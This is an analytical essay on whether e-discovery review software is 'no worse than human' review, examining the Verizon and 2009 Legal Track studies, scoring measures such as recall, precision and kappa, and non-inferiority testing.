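# No-worse-than-human review as a validation standard for AI systems

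## The argument and the terms it depends on

Under a no-worse-than-human standard, an automated system is acceptable if it performs at least as well as the human practice it replaces. The standard sets no fixed level of performance, which makes it attractive wherever people already do a job imperfectly and nobody has agreed how well it should be done. In American litigation, lawyers and vendors have used it since about 2010 to defend software that sorts documents for lawsuits. The founding statement of the argument is *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009), a study that appeared in print in January 2010.

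### Discovery, review and the software

In a civil lawsuit in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other. Lawyers call this discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. The requesting party writes a list of requests, and the producing party searches its own files and hands over every responsive document, meaning every document that falls within a request, unless a privilege protects it (most often attorney-client privilege). A responsive document need not matter much to the case. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) explains that the American federal test is relevance to the request, while some other countries require only documents that help or hurt a party's case.

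The requesting party has to write its requests without seeing the files. If the producing party misses a document, the requesting party usually has no way of knowing that the document exists and cannot easily point out the error. A document in those files can decide a case. In *An Uncommon Task*, a history of how lawyers and computer scientists tested review software together, Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022) give the example of the energy company Enron, whose internal records and emails, obtained in discovery, supported a shareholder suit that ended in $7.2 billion of settlements.

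In manual review, people read and code every document. First-level reviewers, usually junior or contract lawyers, decide whether each one is responsive. Judging privilege takes more legal knowledge and often gets a separate pass. The work is slow. Oard and Webber report that assessors averaged about 25 documents an hour in the 2006 Legal Track, the first in a series of public experiments on legal search that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted until 2011. At that pace, a million documents take 40,000 hours.

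Lawyers first coped by running keyword searches and reading only the hits. These searches miss documents because people describe the same event in different words. Roitblat and colleagues recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron on about 40,000 documents from a case about a train that failed to stop. The lawyers' searches had found about 20% of the relevant documents, though the lawyers believed they had found at least 75%.

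In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers usually code a sample of documents, from which a machine-learning program learns which words and other features go with the responsive ones. The program then scores the remaining documents, and the legal team either treats those above a chosen score as responsive or sends them to human readers. Early systems mostly learned in a separate training phase. In continuous active learning, which The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2023) also calls TAR 2.0, the program keeps learning from each batch that reviewers code and selects the remaining documents most likely to be responsive for them to review next. In generative AI review, the newest variant, a large language model classifies each document from written instructions, with far fewer coded examples.

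People remain involved in all of these. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, distinguish TAR from manual review by how much of the collection people read, which under TAR is a small fraction. A comparison of "machine" with "human" in this field therefore usually compares a few people plus software with many people.

### How to score a review

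Suppose a senior lawyer who knows the case decides that documents 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a collection of ten are responsive. Her decisions are the reference standard, the judgments that evaluators treat as correct when they score people and machines. Reviewer A marks documents 1, 2 and 5 as responsive.

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that a review finds. Reviewer A found two of four, so recall is 50%. Precision is the share of the documents marked responsive that really are responsive, here two of three, or 67%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

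F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Reviewer A that gives 57%. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two figures, so a review cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one. F1 can still mislead, because someone who marked all ten documents as relevant without opening any of them would have 100% recall, 40% precision and the same F1 as Reviewer A. Low recall is also the more serious error in discovery, because it deprives the other side of evidence and can bring sanctions, whereas low precision mostly wastes money. Delgado and colleagues report that the organisers of the Legal Track therefore held that recall should always come first.

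Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive. Reviewer A discarded seven documents, two of them responsive, so elusion is 29%. Oard and Webber warn that in a large collection with few responsive documents, a search could find none of them and still show low elusion. End-to-end recall covers the whole process, including documents lost before review began. In other work, Grossman and Cormack define it so that a responsive document counts as found only if it matches the search terms and the reviewer then labels it correctly. If a keyword filter had removed four more responsive documents before anyone reviewed these ten, even a flawless review of the ten would have an end-to-end recall of only 50%.

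Evaluators can also compare two reviewers with each other, without a reference standard. Simple agreement is the share of all documents on which the reviewers made the same decision. Overlap, a stricter measure, is the number of documents that both marked responsive divided by the number that at least one marked responsive. The table adds a second reviewer and two imaginary systems to the example.

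| | Marked responsive | Recall | Precision | F1 | Agreement with Reviewer A | Overlap with Reviewer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1, 2, 5 | 50% | 67% | 57% | – | – |
| Reviewer B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 70% | 40% |
| System X | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| System Y | 1, 5, 7, 8 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 70% | 40% |

System X makes no errors, and System Y misses three of the four responsive documents, yet both agree with Reviewer A exactly as often as Reviewer B does. An evaluator with only Reviewer A's decisions could not tell the two systems and Reviewer B apart.

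Reference standards have errors too, and even a small error rate can greatly distort results when responsive documents are rare. If 100 of 10,000 documents are responsive, an assessor who catches all 100 but wrongly marks 2% of the rest as responsive will produce a reference standard of 298 "responsive" documents, about two-thirds of them mistakes. Measured against that standard, a system that found exactly the right 100 would score a recall of 34%. Oard and Webber point out more generally that such errors do not simply cancel out.

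Disagreement between assessors also limits the measured performance of any system. Grossman and Cormack cite work by Ellen Voorhees in which pairs of assessors, judging documents for an earlier round of government-run search experiments, had overlaps of 42% to 49%. She concluded that the practical upper bound on measured performance was about 65% precision at 65% recall, since people agreed no better than that.

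### What the law requires

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g), a lawyer who signs a response to a discovery request certifies that it is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and imposes no undue burden, to the best of a belief "formed after a reasonable inquiry". The rule sets no recall figure. According to its official committee note, which a New York magistrate judge quoted in a 2022 ruling summarised by the law firm Sidley, a lawyer meets the duty if the investigation, and the conclusions drawn from it, are reasonable under the circumstances. The test is objective, so good intentions are not enough, and the court must impose an appropriate sanction for a violation, as Sidley notes in its account of an Illinois order.

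Practitioners read this as leaving room for error. The Sedona Conference, an association of lawyers and judges that publishes guidance on litigation, states in its *Commentary on Defense of Process* that an e-discovery process does not have to be perfect, or even the best available, as long as it is reasonable.

The rules also give some weight to completeness. Grossman and Cormack point to Rule 37(a)(4), under which an incomplete response counts as a failure to respond, and they describe a tension between completeness and cost throughout e-discovery. Courts do not always separate completeness from reasonable inquiry. In *Grullon v. Lewis*, which EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight* describes, the court held lawyers to a certification that their response was "complete and correct". Those words do not appear in the passage on discovery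 responses that Grossman and Cormack quote from Rule 26(g). The certification still covered only what the lawyer believed after a reasonable inquiry.

Rule 26(g) is mainly about the quality of an inquiry, while recall and precision measure its result. A careful lawyer can get a poor result from a difficult collection, and a careless one can get a good one by luck, so anyone who uses these scores to show compliance needs an argument connecting them to the quality of the inquiry.

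### The founding argument and its four premises

Roitblat and colleagues assumed that the common practice of having trained reviewers examine each document does a reasonable job, though often at an unreasonable cost. They argued that if a computer system matched the reviewers' performance, it should also count as reasonable. They then compared two commercial systems with new teams of human reviewers, using documents from a completed merger investigation, and concluded that the systems did at least as well.

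The argument has real appeal. It spares a court from having to decide how much recall is enough, a question on which Rule 26(g) is silent, and it avoids holding new methods to a level that the old one never reached. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The human practice is acceptable.
2. The machine scores no worse.
3. The evaluators measured both fairly against a common reference.
4. Equal scores mean equal consequences.

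The conclusion is that the machine is acceptable.

Premise 1 needs more than evidence that courts accepted manual review. According to Bauer (2018), people assumed that manual review was accurate, and courts deferred to the lawyer's professional judgment unless the requesting party could show a deficiency. Since the requesting party could not see what the reviewers had missed, the practice could stay accepted for a long time without anyone measuring its accuracy. To show that manual review was also acceptable, a defender of the premise would need either measurements of its recall and some view of how much recall is enough, or a reason why the practice should be legally acceptable whatever its recall.

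The first option is awkward for advocates of TAR, because much of their case rested on how badly people review documents. Delgado and colleagues report that senior lawyers who checked reviewers' coding for the 2009 Legal Track were startled by "flagrant errors", and that such findings became a standard part of the argument for TAR. Although each such finding makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, it also makes premise 1 harder to believe.

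To support premise 2, a study would need scores for both sides, their margins of error, and a limit, set in advance, on the shortfall that still counts as "no worse". Failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence, since a small study may miss a large one.

Under Premise 3, the people and the machine should review the same documents using the same definition of responsiveness, and the reference standard should come from someone whose decisions neither side helped make. Roitblat and colleagues acknowledged that this is hard. They wrote that they lacked a firm enough foundation to claim to know which documents were truly relevant, and they reported recall and precision mainly so that readers could compare their results with those of other studies.

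Premise 4 is a claim about which documents go missing. Two reviews with 75% recall can miss entirely different quarters of the responsive documents, and one of those quarters may contain the email that would have decided the case. Oard and Webber observe that low recall would be less worrying if a review produced all the important documents, and that high recall could be inadequate if it missed crucial ones. Supporting the premise would require comparing the reviews' errors, weighted by how much they matter. Roitblat and colleagues addressed this by adding the qualification "all other things being equal" to their step from equal performance to legal reasonableness, but their experiment did not test whether other things were equal.

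### Three claims that often run together

People who say that software reviews documents as well as lawyers may mean any of three things. The agreement claim is that the software agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The accuracy claim is that the software is as accurate as people when evaluators score both against a reference standard. The scrutiny claim is that the software should face no more legal scrutiny than people do. Each claim needs its own support. The eleven-page founding paper covers all three subjects. It states a formal hypothesis about rates of agreement, concludes that the systems were at least as "accurate" as people, and then moves to legal reasonableness.

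The agreement claim does not establish the accuracy claim, as Systems X and Y show. Treating one reviewer as the reference standard does not establish accuracy either. If Reviewer A's decisions counted as correct in the ten-document example, Reviewer B, the perfect System X and the poor System Y would all have 67% recall and 50% precision. Oard and Webber show that the F1 score obtained by treating one of two assessors as authoritative is just their overlap in another form. Roitblat and colleagues reported this type of accuracy, since they said they measured it against the original human review. It is evidence of accuracy in the ordinary sense only to the extent that the original reviewers were right.

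A machine may also have an advantage on agreement that has little to do with understanding the documents. Tired or distracted reviewers decide some documents more or less at random. When two such reviewers are compared, both add noise, which lowers their agreement. When one of them is compared with software that gives the same answer every time, only the human adds noise. Roitblat and colleagues pointed this out themselves. Consistency is a virtue in a reviewer, but a consistent system can still be wrong about a whole category of documents.

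The scrutiny claim doesn't follow from the accuracy claim. Someone could accept that TAR and manual review have equal recall and still want closer checks on TAR, perhaps because one badly chosen training set can affect every decision in the collection. Someone else could think TAR is less accurate and still object to demanding proof from its users that nobody demands from users of manual review. They disagree about what scrutiny is for and who should bear its cost.

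Equal scrutiny could also mean examining both AI and human review more closely. Delgado and colleagues quote Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, who wrote in 2011 that if a party challenged technology-assisted review (TAR) before him, he would want to know whether it had found responsive documents with "reasonably high recall and high precision". A system could fail this absolute test even if it performed as well as human reviewers. Applied evenly, the test would also require lawyers who rely on manual review to measure their results.

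## The studies that made reviewers the baseline

Much of the case that software reviews documents as well as people do comes from two comparisons, published in 2010 and 2011. Their designs differ in almost every detail, and both have weaknesses that their authors mostly acknowledged.

### The Verizon merger review

For their 2010 study, Roitblat and colleagues had access to a document review that Verizon had already completed. When Verizon bought the telecoms company MCI, the US Department of Justice requested documents to check the deal for antitrust problems. Verizon collected 2.3 million documents from 83 employees, or 1.6 million without duplicates. A team of 225 attorneys reviewed them over about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document, and Verizon handed over 176,440 items.

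About two years later the researchers drew a random sample of 5,000 of these documents. Two teams of five professional reviewers, Teams A and B, each read the whole sample without seeing the original decisions. Two e-discovery vendors volunteered their software, Systems C and D, which classified about 1.8 million documents, also without the original decisions. The researchers scored all four against the original review.

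| Review | Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | People | 48.8% | 19.7% | 28.0% |
| Team B | People | 53.9% | 18.3% | 27.3% |
| System C | Software | 45.8% | 27.1% | 34.1% |
| System D | Software | 52.7% | 29.5% | 37.8% |

(Some later accounts give Team B's recall as 52.9%, following a table by Grossman and Cormack. The published counts are 263 of 488, which is 53.9%.)

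In the study by Roitblat and colleagues, human Team B had the highest recall and System C the lowest, eight points apart. This contradicts their conclusion that the two systems were at least as accurate as the human teams "on every measure."

The systems did better on precision, partly because they marked fewer documents. The original attorneys had marked about 10% of the sample as responsive. Teams A and B marked 24% and 29%, and the systems marked 16% to 17% of the larger set. Team A marked 1,209 documents, but the original review had marked 488 as responsive, so the team's precision could not have exceeded about 40%. The researchers also calculated a score that measures how well a reviewer distinguishes responsive documents from the rest, regardless of how readily the reviewer marks documents as responsive. The people did no better than the software on that score either.

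A more basic difficulty is that the original review was both the accepted practice that the software had to match and the source of the answers used to score it. Roitblat and colleagues acknowledged that it was not a very solid standard, since few of the 225 attorneys knew much about the business issues or the case strategy, and their long hours almost certainly caused fatigue and inattention.

Patrick Oot, a co-author of the study and a senior litigator at Verizon, had ruled on the 1,487 documents on which Teams A and B disagreed. Grossman and Cormack combined his rulings with the decisions on which the teams agreed to make an alternative reference standard. Under this standard, Team A's recall rose to 77.1% and its precision to 60.9%, while Team B's rose to 83.6% and 55.5%. The original review's recall, calculated from the published counts, was only about 23% and its precision about 44%,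 although the Justice Department had accepted the production. This standard isn't neutral either, because it counts Teams A and B as right wherever they agreed. Still, switching to it more than doubled the teams' F1 scores, whereas the gaps between people and software in the table are only 6 to 11 points. Grossman and Cormack judged the comparison inconclusive for this reason.

The researchers could not fairly score both systems against Oot's rulings, because one vendor had used those rulings to build its classifications. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) complain that the study never reported how the other system would have scored against them. They also say access to the rulings gave the first vendor an unfair advantage in the published comparison. This complaint seems weaker, because that comparison scored both vendors against the original decisions,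 which neither had seen. Still, the rulings may have helped a little. The adjudicated decisions agreed with the original review on 80% of documents, compared with 76% for Team A and 72% for Team B, so the vendor probably learned from better examples than either team alone would have supplied.

### Five topics from the 2009 Legal Track

Grossman and Cormack took their data from the 2009 round of the Legal Track. The organisers supplied 836,165 Enron emails and attachments, along with an invented legal complaint and seven invented requests for documents, called topics. Eleven teams took part, using whatever mix of software and human effort they liked. Each topic had a senior lawyer, called the topic authority, who told the teams what counted as responsive.

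To score the teams, the organisers recruited other people to read a sample of about 7,000 documents for each topic. On some topics these first-pass assessors were mostly volunteer law students, and on others they were lawyers employed by professional review companies. Grossman and Cormack also used the assessors' decisions as a stand-in for a manual review. From the samples, they estimated how the assessors would have scored if they had read the whole collection, and compared the estimates with the results of two teams, the San Francisco firm H5 and the University of Waterloo. An asterisk marks a statistically significant advantage.

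| Topic | TAR team | Assessors | Recall: TAR | Recall: assessors | Precision: TAR | Precision: assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201: "prepay" commodity deals | Waterloo | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2%* | 5.0% |
| 202: deals under an accounting rule | Waterloo | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4%* | 26.7% |
| 203: financial forecasts | Waterloo | Professionals | 86.5%* | 25.2% | 69.2%* | 12.5% |
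| 204: destroying or keeping documents | H5 | Professionals | 76.2%* | 36.9% | 84.4%* | 25.5% |
| 207: football and gambling | Waterloo | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7%* | 31.7% |

The average recall difference of 17 points was not statistically significant and came entirely from Topics 203 and 204. On the other three topics, the assessors' recall was either within three points of Waterloo's or well above it.

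The evidence on precision is much stronger, with a significant advantage for TAR on four of five topics. Even a modest error rate can produce precision as low as some of the assessors' figures. Waterloo's results imply that roughly 2,500 documents in the collection were responsive to Topic 201. The assessors found three-quarters of those with 5% precision, which would require wrongly marking only about 4% of the other 830,000 or so documents as responsive.

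A person read every document that Waterloo submitted. Across its four topics, people first searched for and judged about 12,500 documents, spending 22 seconds on each. Those judgments trained a program that Cormack had adapted from spam filtering. People then read about 50,000 more documents in the order the program ranked them, spending three seconds on each. The whole effort took about 118 hours.

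That last detail is the basis of what Keeling and colleagues call the core issue with the study. People on the TAR side removed the software's mistakes before anyone measured precision, the measure on which TAR had a clear advantage, so the data can't show how much of that advantage came from the software and how much from the people. This may not matter much to a client choosing between two complete processes, but it matters a great deal to anyone who cites the study as evidence about software working alone.

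### How the design affected the scores

Grossman and Cormack chose H5 and Waterloo because they thought these two teams were the most likely to show that TAR could improve on manual review. They already knew that the two had produced the best results on the five topics, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. They applied a statistical correction for picking two teams out of eleven, and the significant differences survived it. The correction accounts for the chance that a team did well by luck, but not for the two teams being atypical.

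The other teams' scores suggest that H5 and Waterloo weren't typical. Keeling and colleagues averaged all 24 sets of results that teams submitted in 2009 and found recall of 41.4%, far below the assessors' 59.3%, and precision of 51.3%, above the assessors' 31.7%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, because the 24 submissions cover seven topics and the assessors' averages cover only five. One of the extra topics drew so few appeals that the organisers did not trust its scores, and none of the four submissions on it reached 8% recall. Without the two extra topics, the remaining 17 submissions average about 49% recall and 56% precision, so the teams' recall is still lower than the assessors', but by a smaller margin. If H5 and Waterloo are also left out, average recall on the same five topics falls to about 38%.

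The human scores came from assessors who read samples to grade other people's work, and nobody carried out a complete manual review. Grossman and Cormack argue that this probably raised the assessors' scores. Responsive documents were more common in the samples than in the collection, so readers were less likely to miss them out of tedium, and the assessors had more detailed guidance than the teams did. Keeling and colleagues argue that the scores were biased in the other direction because some of the volunteers were inexperienced. But inexperience doesn't explain the recall figures. The law students found 76% and 80% of the responsive documents on their two topics, while the lowest figures, 25% and 37%, came from professionals.

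The reference standard began as the assessors' own decisions. Teams could appeal any decision they disagreed with, and the topic authority's ruling then replaced the assessor's. An assessor's decision therefore counted as an error if a team successfully appealed it, and any mistake that nobody appealed counted as correct.

Keeling and colleagues call this process biased towards the TAR teams. In their 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack had noted that a few assessor errors went unappealed, which had the opposite effect, raising the assessors' scores and lowering the teams'. If the teams had appealed every disagreement and the authority had ruled impartially, neither side would have gained an advantage. The process is still troubling because the authority heard only from the teams, who had up to ten hours of its time beforehand and submitted written grounds for their appeals. Appeals could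 also change scores substantially. Roitblat and colleagues report that in the 2008 round, which had the same design, topic authorities upheld about 80% of appeals, and one team's recall on one topic rose by 47% as a result.

### Webber and the variation among reviewers

William Webber, an information retrieval researcher, was among the first to respond. In a blog post quoted in Durusau (2011), *How accurate can manual review be?*, he said that Grossman and Cormack's article had inspired his workshop paper, "Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review". Keeling and colleagues use that paper mainly against the Verizon study. Webber observed that the original decisions, made by more than 200 attorneys, were probably subject to the same variability the study found among its reviewers. Keeling and colleagues also cite him in support of a better benchmark, the judgment of a small team of lawyers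 who know the subject.

The averages in the 2011 study also hide variation among reviewers. In the topic table, the assessors' recall runs from 25% to 80% and their precision from 5% to 89%. Some of that spread must come from the topics, since no group of assessors judged all five. But the best human result was as good as TAR's. On Topic 207, the professional reviewers' F1 was 83.7%, against 82.8% for Waterloo, and the difference was not statistically significant. Whether software is "no worse than human" could depend heavily on which group of reviewers it is compared with.

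Credentials may be a poor guide to who reviews well. eDiscovery Daily, a vendor's blog, describes a later experiment in which Webber found that two careful, unsupervised high-school students were as reliable as professional reviewers. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues also report "several anomalous behaviour patterns" among trained barristers reviewing documents for a major Irish lawsuit.

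Researchers disagree about why reviewers differ. According to the e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), a practitioner's blog post, Grossman and Cormack attribute the inconsistency to human error, whereas Webber and two co-authors suggest that judgments of relevance are inherently fuzzy. If the cause is error, a careful senior lawyer can correct the mistakes, and a system that scores higher against that lawyer's decisions is more accurate. But if reasonable lawyers read the same request differently, a high score partly shows that a team shared one lawyer's reading, and a team that had spent hours questioning that lawyer would have an advantage.

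In their 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack offered some evidence for error. They examined 211 responsive documents that assessors had missed on two topics and judged that only 4% were open to reasonable disagreement. However, they made those judgments themselves and looked only at documents that the topic authority had already ruled responsive. A reviewer without the authority's guidelines could reasonably have rejected another 31%, so the study doesn't rule out Webber's view.

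### The 2020 defence of attorney review

Keeling and his co-authors, two lawyers and two consultants, wrote that they used predictive coding, a form of TAR, in almost all their matters. Besides criticising the earlier studies, they still argued that the software could not reliably pick out the documents that lawyers use at depositions and trial, and that relying on it alone risked exposing confidential material. They also presented data from a large production they called Project A to show how much attorneys could add.

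In Project A, the software scored each document, and the legal team set a cut-off intended to capture 75% of the responsive documents. Attorneys then read documents above the cut-off and rejected those they considered non-responsive. To check the attorneys' work, subject-matter experts independently re-read a sample of 1,602 documents. The 2020 article reported that attorney review had raised precision from 80.7% to 96.4% and lowered recall by less than three percentage points.

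Those figures were wrong. In *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) estimated from other numbers in the article that precision had risen only to about 89%. In a reply also titled *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) admitted a miscalculation and published the missing counts. The attorneys had kept 1,384 of the 1,602 documents, and the experts agreed that 1,190 of those were responsive. The attorneys had rejected the other 218, but the experts considered 57 of them responsive.

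On the corrected figures, attorney review raised precision from 77.8% to 86.0% and lowered recall from 75% to 71.6%. F1 rose slightly, from 76.4% to 78.2%. Keeling and colleagues called the loss of recall small and maintained that their conclusions still held. They stressed that the attorneys had kept hundreds of thousands of non-responsive documents out of the production, which benefits the producing party. But about one in four of the documents the attorneys rejected was responsive. Keeling and colleagues estimated that the population under review contained 3.4 million responsive documents, so the 3.4-point loss of recall amounts to roughly 118,000 of them.

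The requesting party may still have received some of these, because the production also included emails and attachments that belonged with higher-scoring documents. The authors estimated the production's overall recall at 92.7%. That figure covers the complete process, so it can't show whether attorneys or software did better.

Grossman and Cormack described the result as an unremarkable trade of recall for precision. They noted that Keeling and colleagues had called recall the more important measure, and that the evidence came from a single collection and lacked confidence intervals. Their other objection seems decisive against the claim in the article's subtitle to reaffirm "the superiority of human attorneys". Project A compared software alone with software followed by attorney review, and no attorneys reviewed the collection without software. The experiment could therefore show whether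 a human check adds something to TAR, but not that people review better than machines.

### From "can" to "does"

In the title of their 2011 paper, Grossman and Cormack claimed that technology-assisted review (TAR) "can be" more effective than exhaustive manual review. In the conclusion they wrote "can (and does)", but cautioned that not all technology-assisted reviews are equal. For the reviews they measured, "does" is fair for average F1 and precision, but not for average recall. In a later summary of the study, Grossman returned to the weaker wording, writing that "carefully designed technology-assisted review can produce better results".

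A few good examples of what TAR can do are enough to refute the belief that reading every document always gives the best result, even if they come from two unusually strong teams. They are much less useful to a lawyer defending a particular review. On the five topics in the 2011 study, the teams' recall ranged from 3% to 87%, so knowing that a review used TAR is very little help in estimating how much it found. Supporting Premise 2 requires a measurement of the system and team at hand, or good evidence that they resemble H5 or Waterloo.

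The distinction was easily lost in practice. According to Keeling and colleagues, the first American court to approve predictive coding, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), relied heavily on both studies. The court listed the "superiority" of computer-assisted review to manual review and keyword searching among its reasons. It also acknowledged that the technology was not perfect or right for every case. Keeling and colleagues write that advocates nevertheless overstated the decision too, reporting that the court had "ordered" or "required" predictive coding.

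Keeling and colleagues also question whether either study used the right baseline. In their experience, lawyers now cut a large collection down with search terms or software and read what is left, rather than reading every document. In 2020, Keeling and colleagues knew of no study that compared predictive coding alone with that practice.

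## What "no worse" means as a statistical claim

Neither the 2010 study nor the 2011 study set a limit in advance on how far software could fall short of people and still count as "no worse". Grossman and Cormack had little need for one because they wanted to show that TAR could beat manual review. Roitblat and colleagues did need one, because their formal hypothesis was that two human reviewers would agree with each other no more often than a computer system agreed with the original review.

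Drug regulators face the same problem when a company claims that a new drug is no worse than an existing one. They assess such claims using non-inferiority trials, and most of the logic of these trials also applies to document review.

### The test

A company usually runs a non-inferiority trial because an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo instead would be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The trial starts from the presumption that the new drug is worse than the old one by some fixed margin or more, and the company has to overturn that presumption. With recall in place of a drug's effect, and a margin d:

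Presumption: machine recall − human recall ≤ −d

Claim to prove: machine recall − human recall > −d

The evaluator fixes the margin d, scores the machine and human reviews, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the machine's score minus the human's. This interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The machine passes only if the lower end of the interval is above −d, so a machine whose true shortfall is exactly d has a 2.5% chance of passing.

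Suppose the margin is 10 points and the machine's measured recall is 2 points below the reviewers'. The machine passes if the interval runs from −6 to +2, but fails if it runs from −13 to +9, because the study was then too small to rule out a shortfall of more than 10 points. An interval from −8 to −1 also passes, even though it shows that the machine is worse. The FDA includes this case among its examples, and it warns that a successful trial will only rarely justify calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar". A lawyer who has shown non-inferiority on recall has shown that any loss is smaller than the margin, which is a weaker claim than "as good as people".

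A margin on recall also needs a lower limit on precision or an upper limit on the number of documents produced, since software could pass any recall test by marking every document responsive.

### Why "no significant difference" is weaker

An ordinary significance test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two reviews are equally good, and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. Small or noisy studies seldom produce a significant difference, even when one review is worse, so treating "no significant difference" as "no worse" makes the claim easier to support with a weaker study.

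On Topic 202 in the 2011 study, which concerned deals under an accounting rule, Waterloo's recall was 67.3% and the law students' was 79.9%. Grossman and Cormack reported this 12.6-point shortfall as not statistically significant, but it can't pass a 10-point margin, because the confidence interval must include shortfalls larger than the one measured.

The article gives no interval, but readers can calculate its minimum width. Grossman and Cormack estimated the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) by repeatedly resampling their data, and then calculated P, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. They reported that P was above 0.1. Under the normal distribution they assumed, the difference was therefore less than 1.645 standard errors, so one standard error was at least 12.6 / 1.645, or 7.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96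 standard errors either way, which is at least 15 points here, so it ran from −27.6 or lower to +2.4 or higher. Because the lower end is below −25, the result would not have met even a 25-point margin.

On Topic 207 (football and gambling), Waterloo was only 2.9 points behind, but the result would still fail a 5-point margin because the same arithmetic puts the lower end of the interval at −6.4 or below. On Topics 203 and 204, TAR's advantage was large and significant enough to pass at any margin. The article's non-significant results are therefore not proof of equal recall.

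The table uses counts from the Verizon merger review to compare each system's recall with each re-review team's. The original decisions are the reference standard.

| Comparison | Recall difference | 95% interval | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C minus Team A | −2.9 | −7.4 to +1.5 | Fails | Passes |
| System C minus Team B | −8.1 | −12.5 to −3.6 | Fails | Fails |
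| System D minus Team A | +3.9 | −0.5 to +8.4 | Passes | Passes |
| System D minus Team B | −1.2 | −5.6 to +3.2 | Fails | Passes |

System C's recall was below Team B's by more than chance would explain. The other three comparisons would show no significant difference in an ordinary test, but only one of them passes as "no worse" with a 5-point margin. Roitblat and colleagues could have reached a clear verdict on recall if they had named a margin and a team beforehand. Now that the results are known, anyone can choose a margin and a team that give the verdict they want.

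### How many responsive documents a test needs

Only responsive documents count towards recall, so the size of a recall test depends on how many of them the sample contains. Suppose the people and the machine review the same documents and have the same true recall. Let q be the share of responsive documents that exactly one of them finds. The number of responsive documents needed is then approximately

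n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval. The 0.84 gives a machine that truly equals the reviewers an 80% chance of passing. If both have 75% recall and their misses are unrelated, q is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375. For a 5-point margin:

n = 7.84 × 0.375 / 0.05² ≈ 1,180

Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, a 10-point margin needs only about 290 responsive documents. If the machine is actually 2 points worse than the people, the requirement rises to more than 3,300 for the same 80% chance of passing a 5-point margin. The requirement falls if the people and the machine tend to miss the same documents. With q at 0.2, a 5-point margin needs about 630.

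Finding 1,180 responsive documents takes the most work. With a simple random sample, an evaluator would have to read about 11,800 documents if 10% of the collection were responsive, and about 118,000 if 1% were. At 25 documents an hour, the pace of the 2006 Legal Track assessors, the larger sample would take over 4,700 hours, and the reading would have to be good enough to serve as a reference standard. Sampling more heavily where responsive documents are likely to be can reduce the work, but the evaluator must still sample enough of the rest to estimate what both reviews missed. The Verizon sample of 5,000 contained 488 documents that the original attorneys had marked responsive, fewer than half the number this calculation calls for.

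### Agreement when responsive documents are rare

The systems did clearly better than the human teams on agreement, the measure in Roitblat and colleagues' hypothesis. Systems C and D agreed with the original review on 83.2% and 83.6% of documents, compared with 75.6% for Team A and 72.0% for Team B.

A system that marked every document non-responsive would have won this comparison by a wider margin. The original attorneys had marked 4,512 of the 5,000 sampled documents non-responsive, so such a system would have agreed with them 90.2% of the time, even though its recall would have been zero.

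This happens because simple agreement is a weighted average:

Agreement = (share responsive × recall) + (share non-responsive × share of those correctly rejected)

When 10% of documents are responsive, 90% of the agreement score depends on the nonresponsive ones. The table splits each score into its responsive and nonresponsive parts and adds two measures that correct for the rarity of responsive documents.

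| Review | Agreement with original | Points from responsive documents | Points from non-responsive documents | Positive agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 75.6% | 4.8 | 70.8 | 28.0% | 0.16 |
| Team B | 72.0% | 5.3 | 66.7 | 27.3% | 0.15 |
| System C | 83.2% | 4.3 | 78.9 | 34.1% | 0.25 |
| System D | 83.6% | 5.0 | 78.6 | 37.8% | 0.29 |
| Marks nothing | 90.2% | 0 | 90.2 | 0% | 0 |

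Responsive documents contribute about 5 points to every real review's score. Nearly all of the systems' advantage comes from rejecting more of the documents that the original attorneys had also rejected.

Roitblat and colleagues knew about this problem and reported several measures that avoid it. Positive agreement ignores the documents that both sides rejected, and its formula turns out to be the same as F1. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance, given how many documents each marks:

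Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the program that marks nothing, observed and chance agreement are both 90.2%, so kappa is zero. The real systems still score higher than the teams on both measures, so the agreement claim holds after correcting for chance, although the headline percentages were poor evidence for it.

However, kappa doesn't show whether a machine is no worse at finding responsive documents. It ranks System C well above Team B, even though Team B found 8 percentage points more of them, because System C raised far fewer false alarms. Kappa also depends on how rare responsive documents are. A reviewer who finds 80% of responsive documents and correctly rejects 90% of the others has a kappa of 0.70 if half the documents are responsive, but only 0.12 if 1% are. An evaluator can use kappa to compare reviewers on one collection, but it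 is a poor way to compare them across collections.

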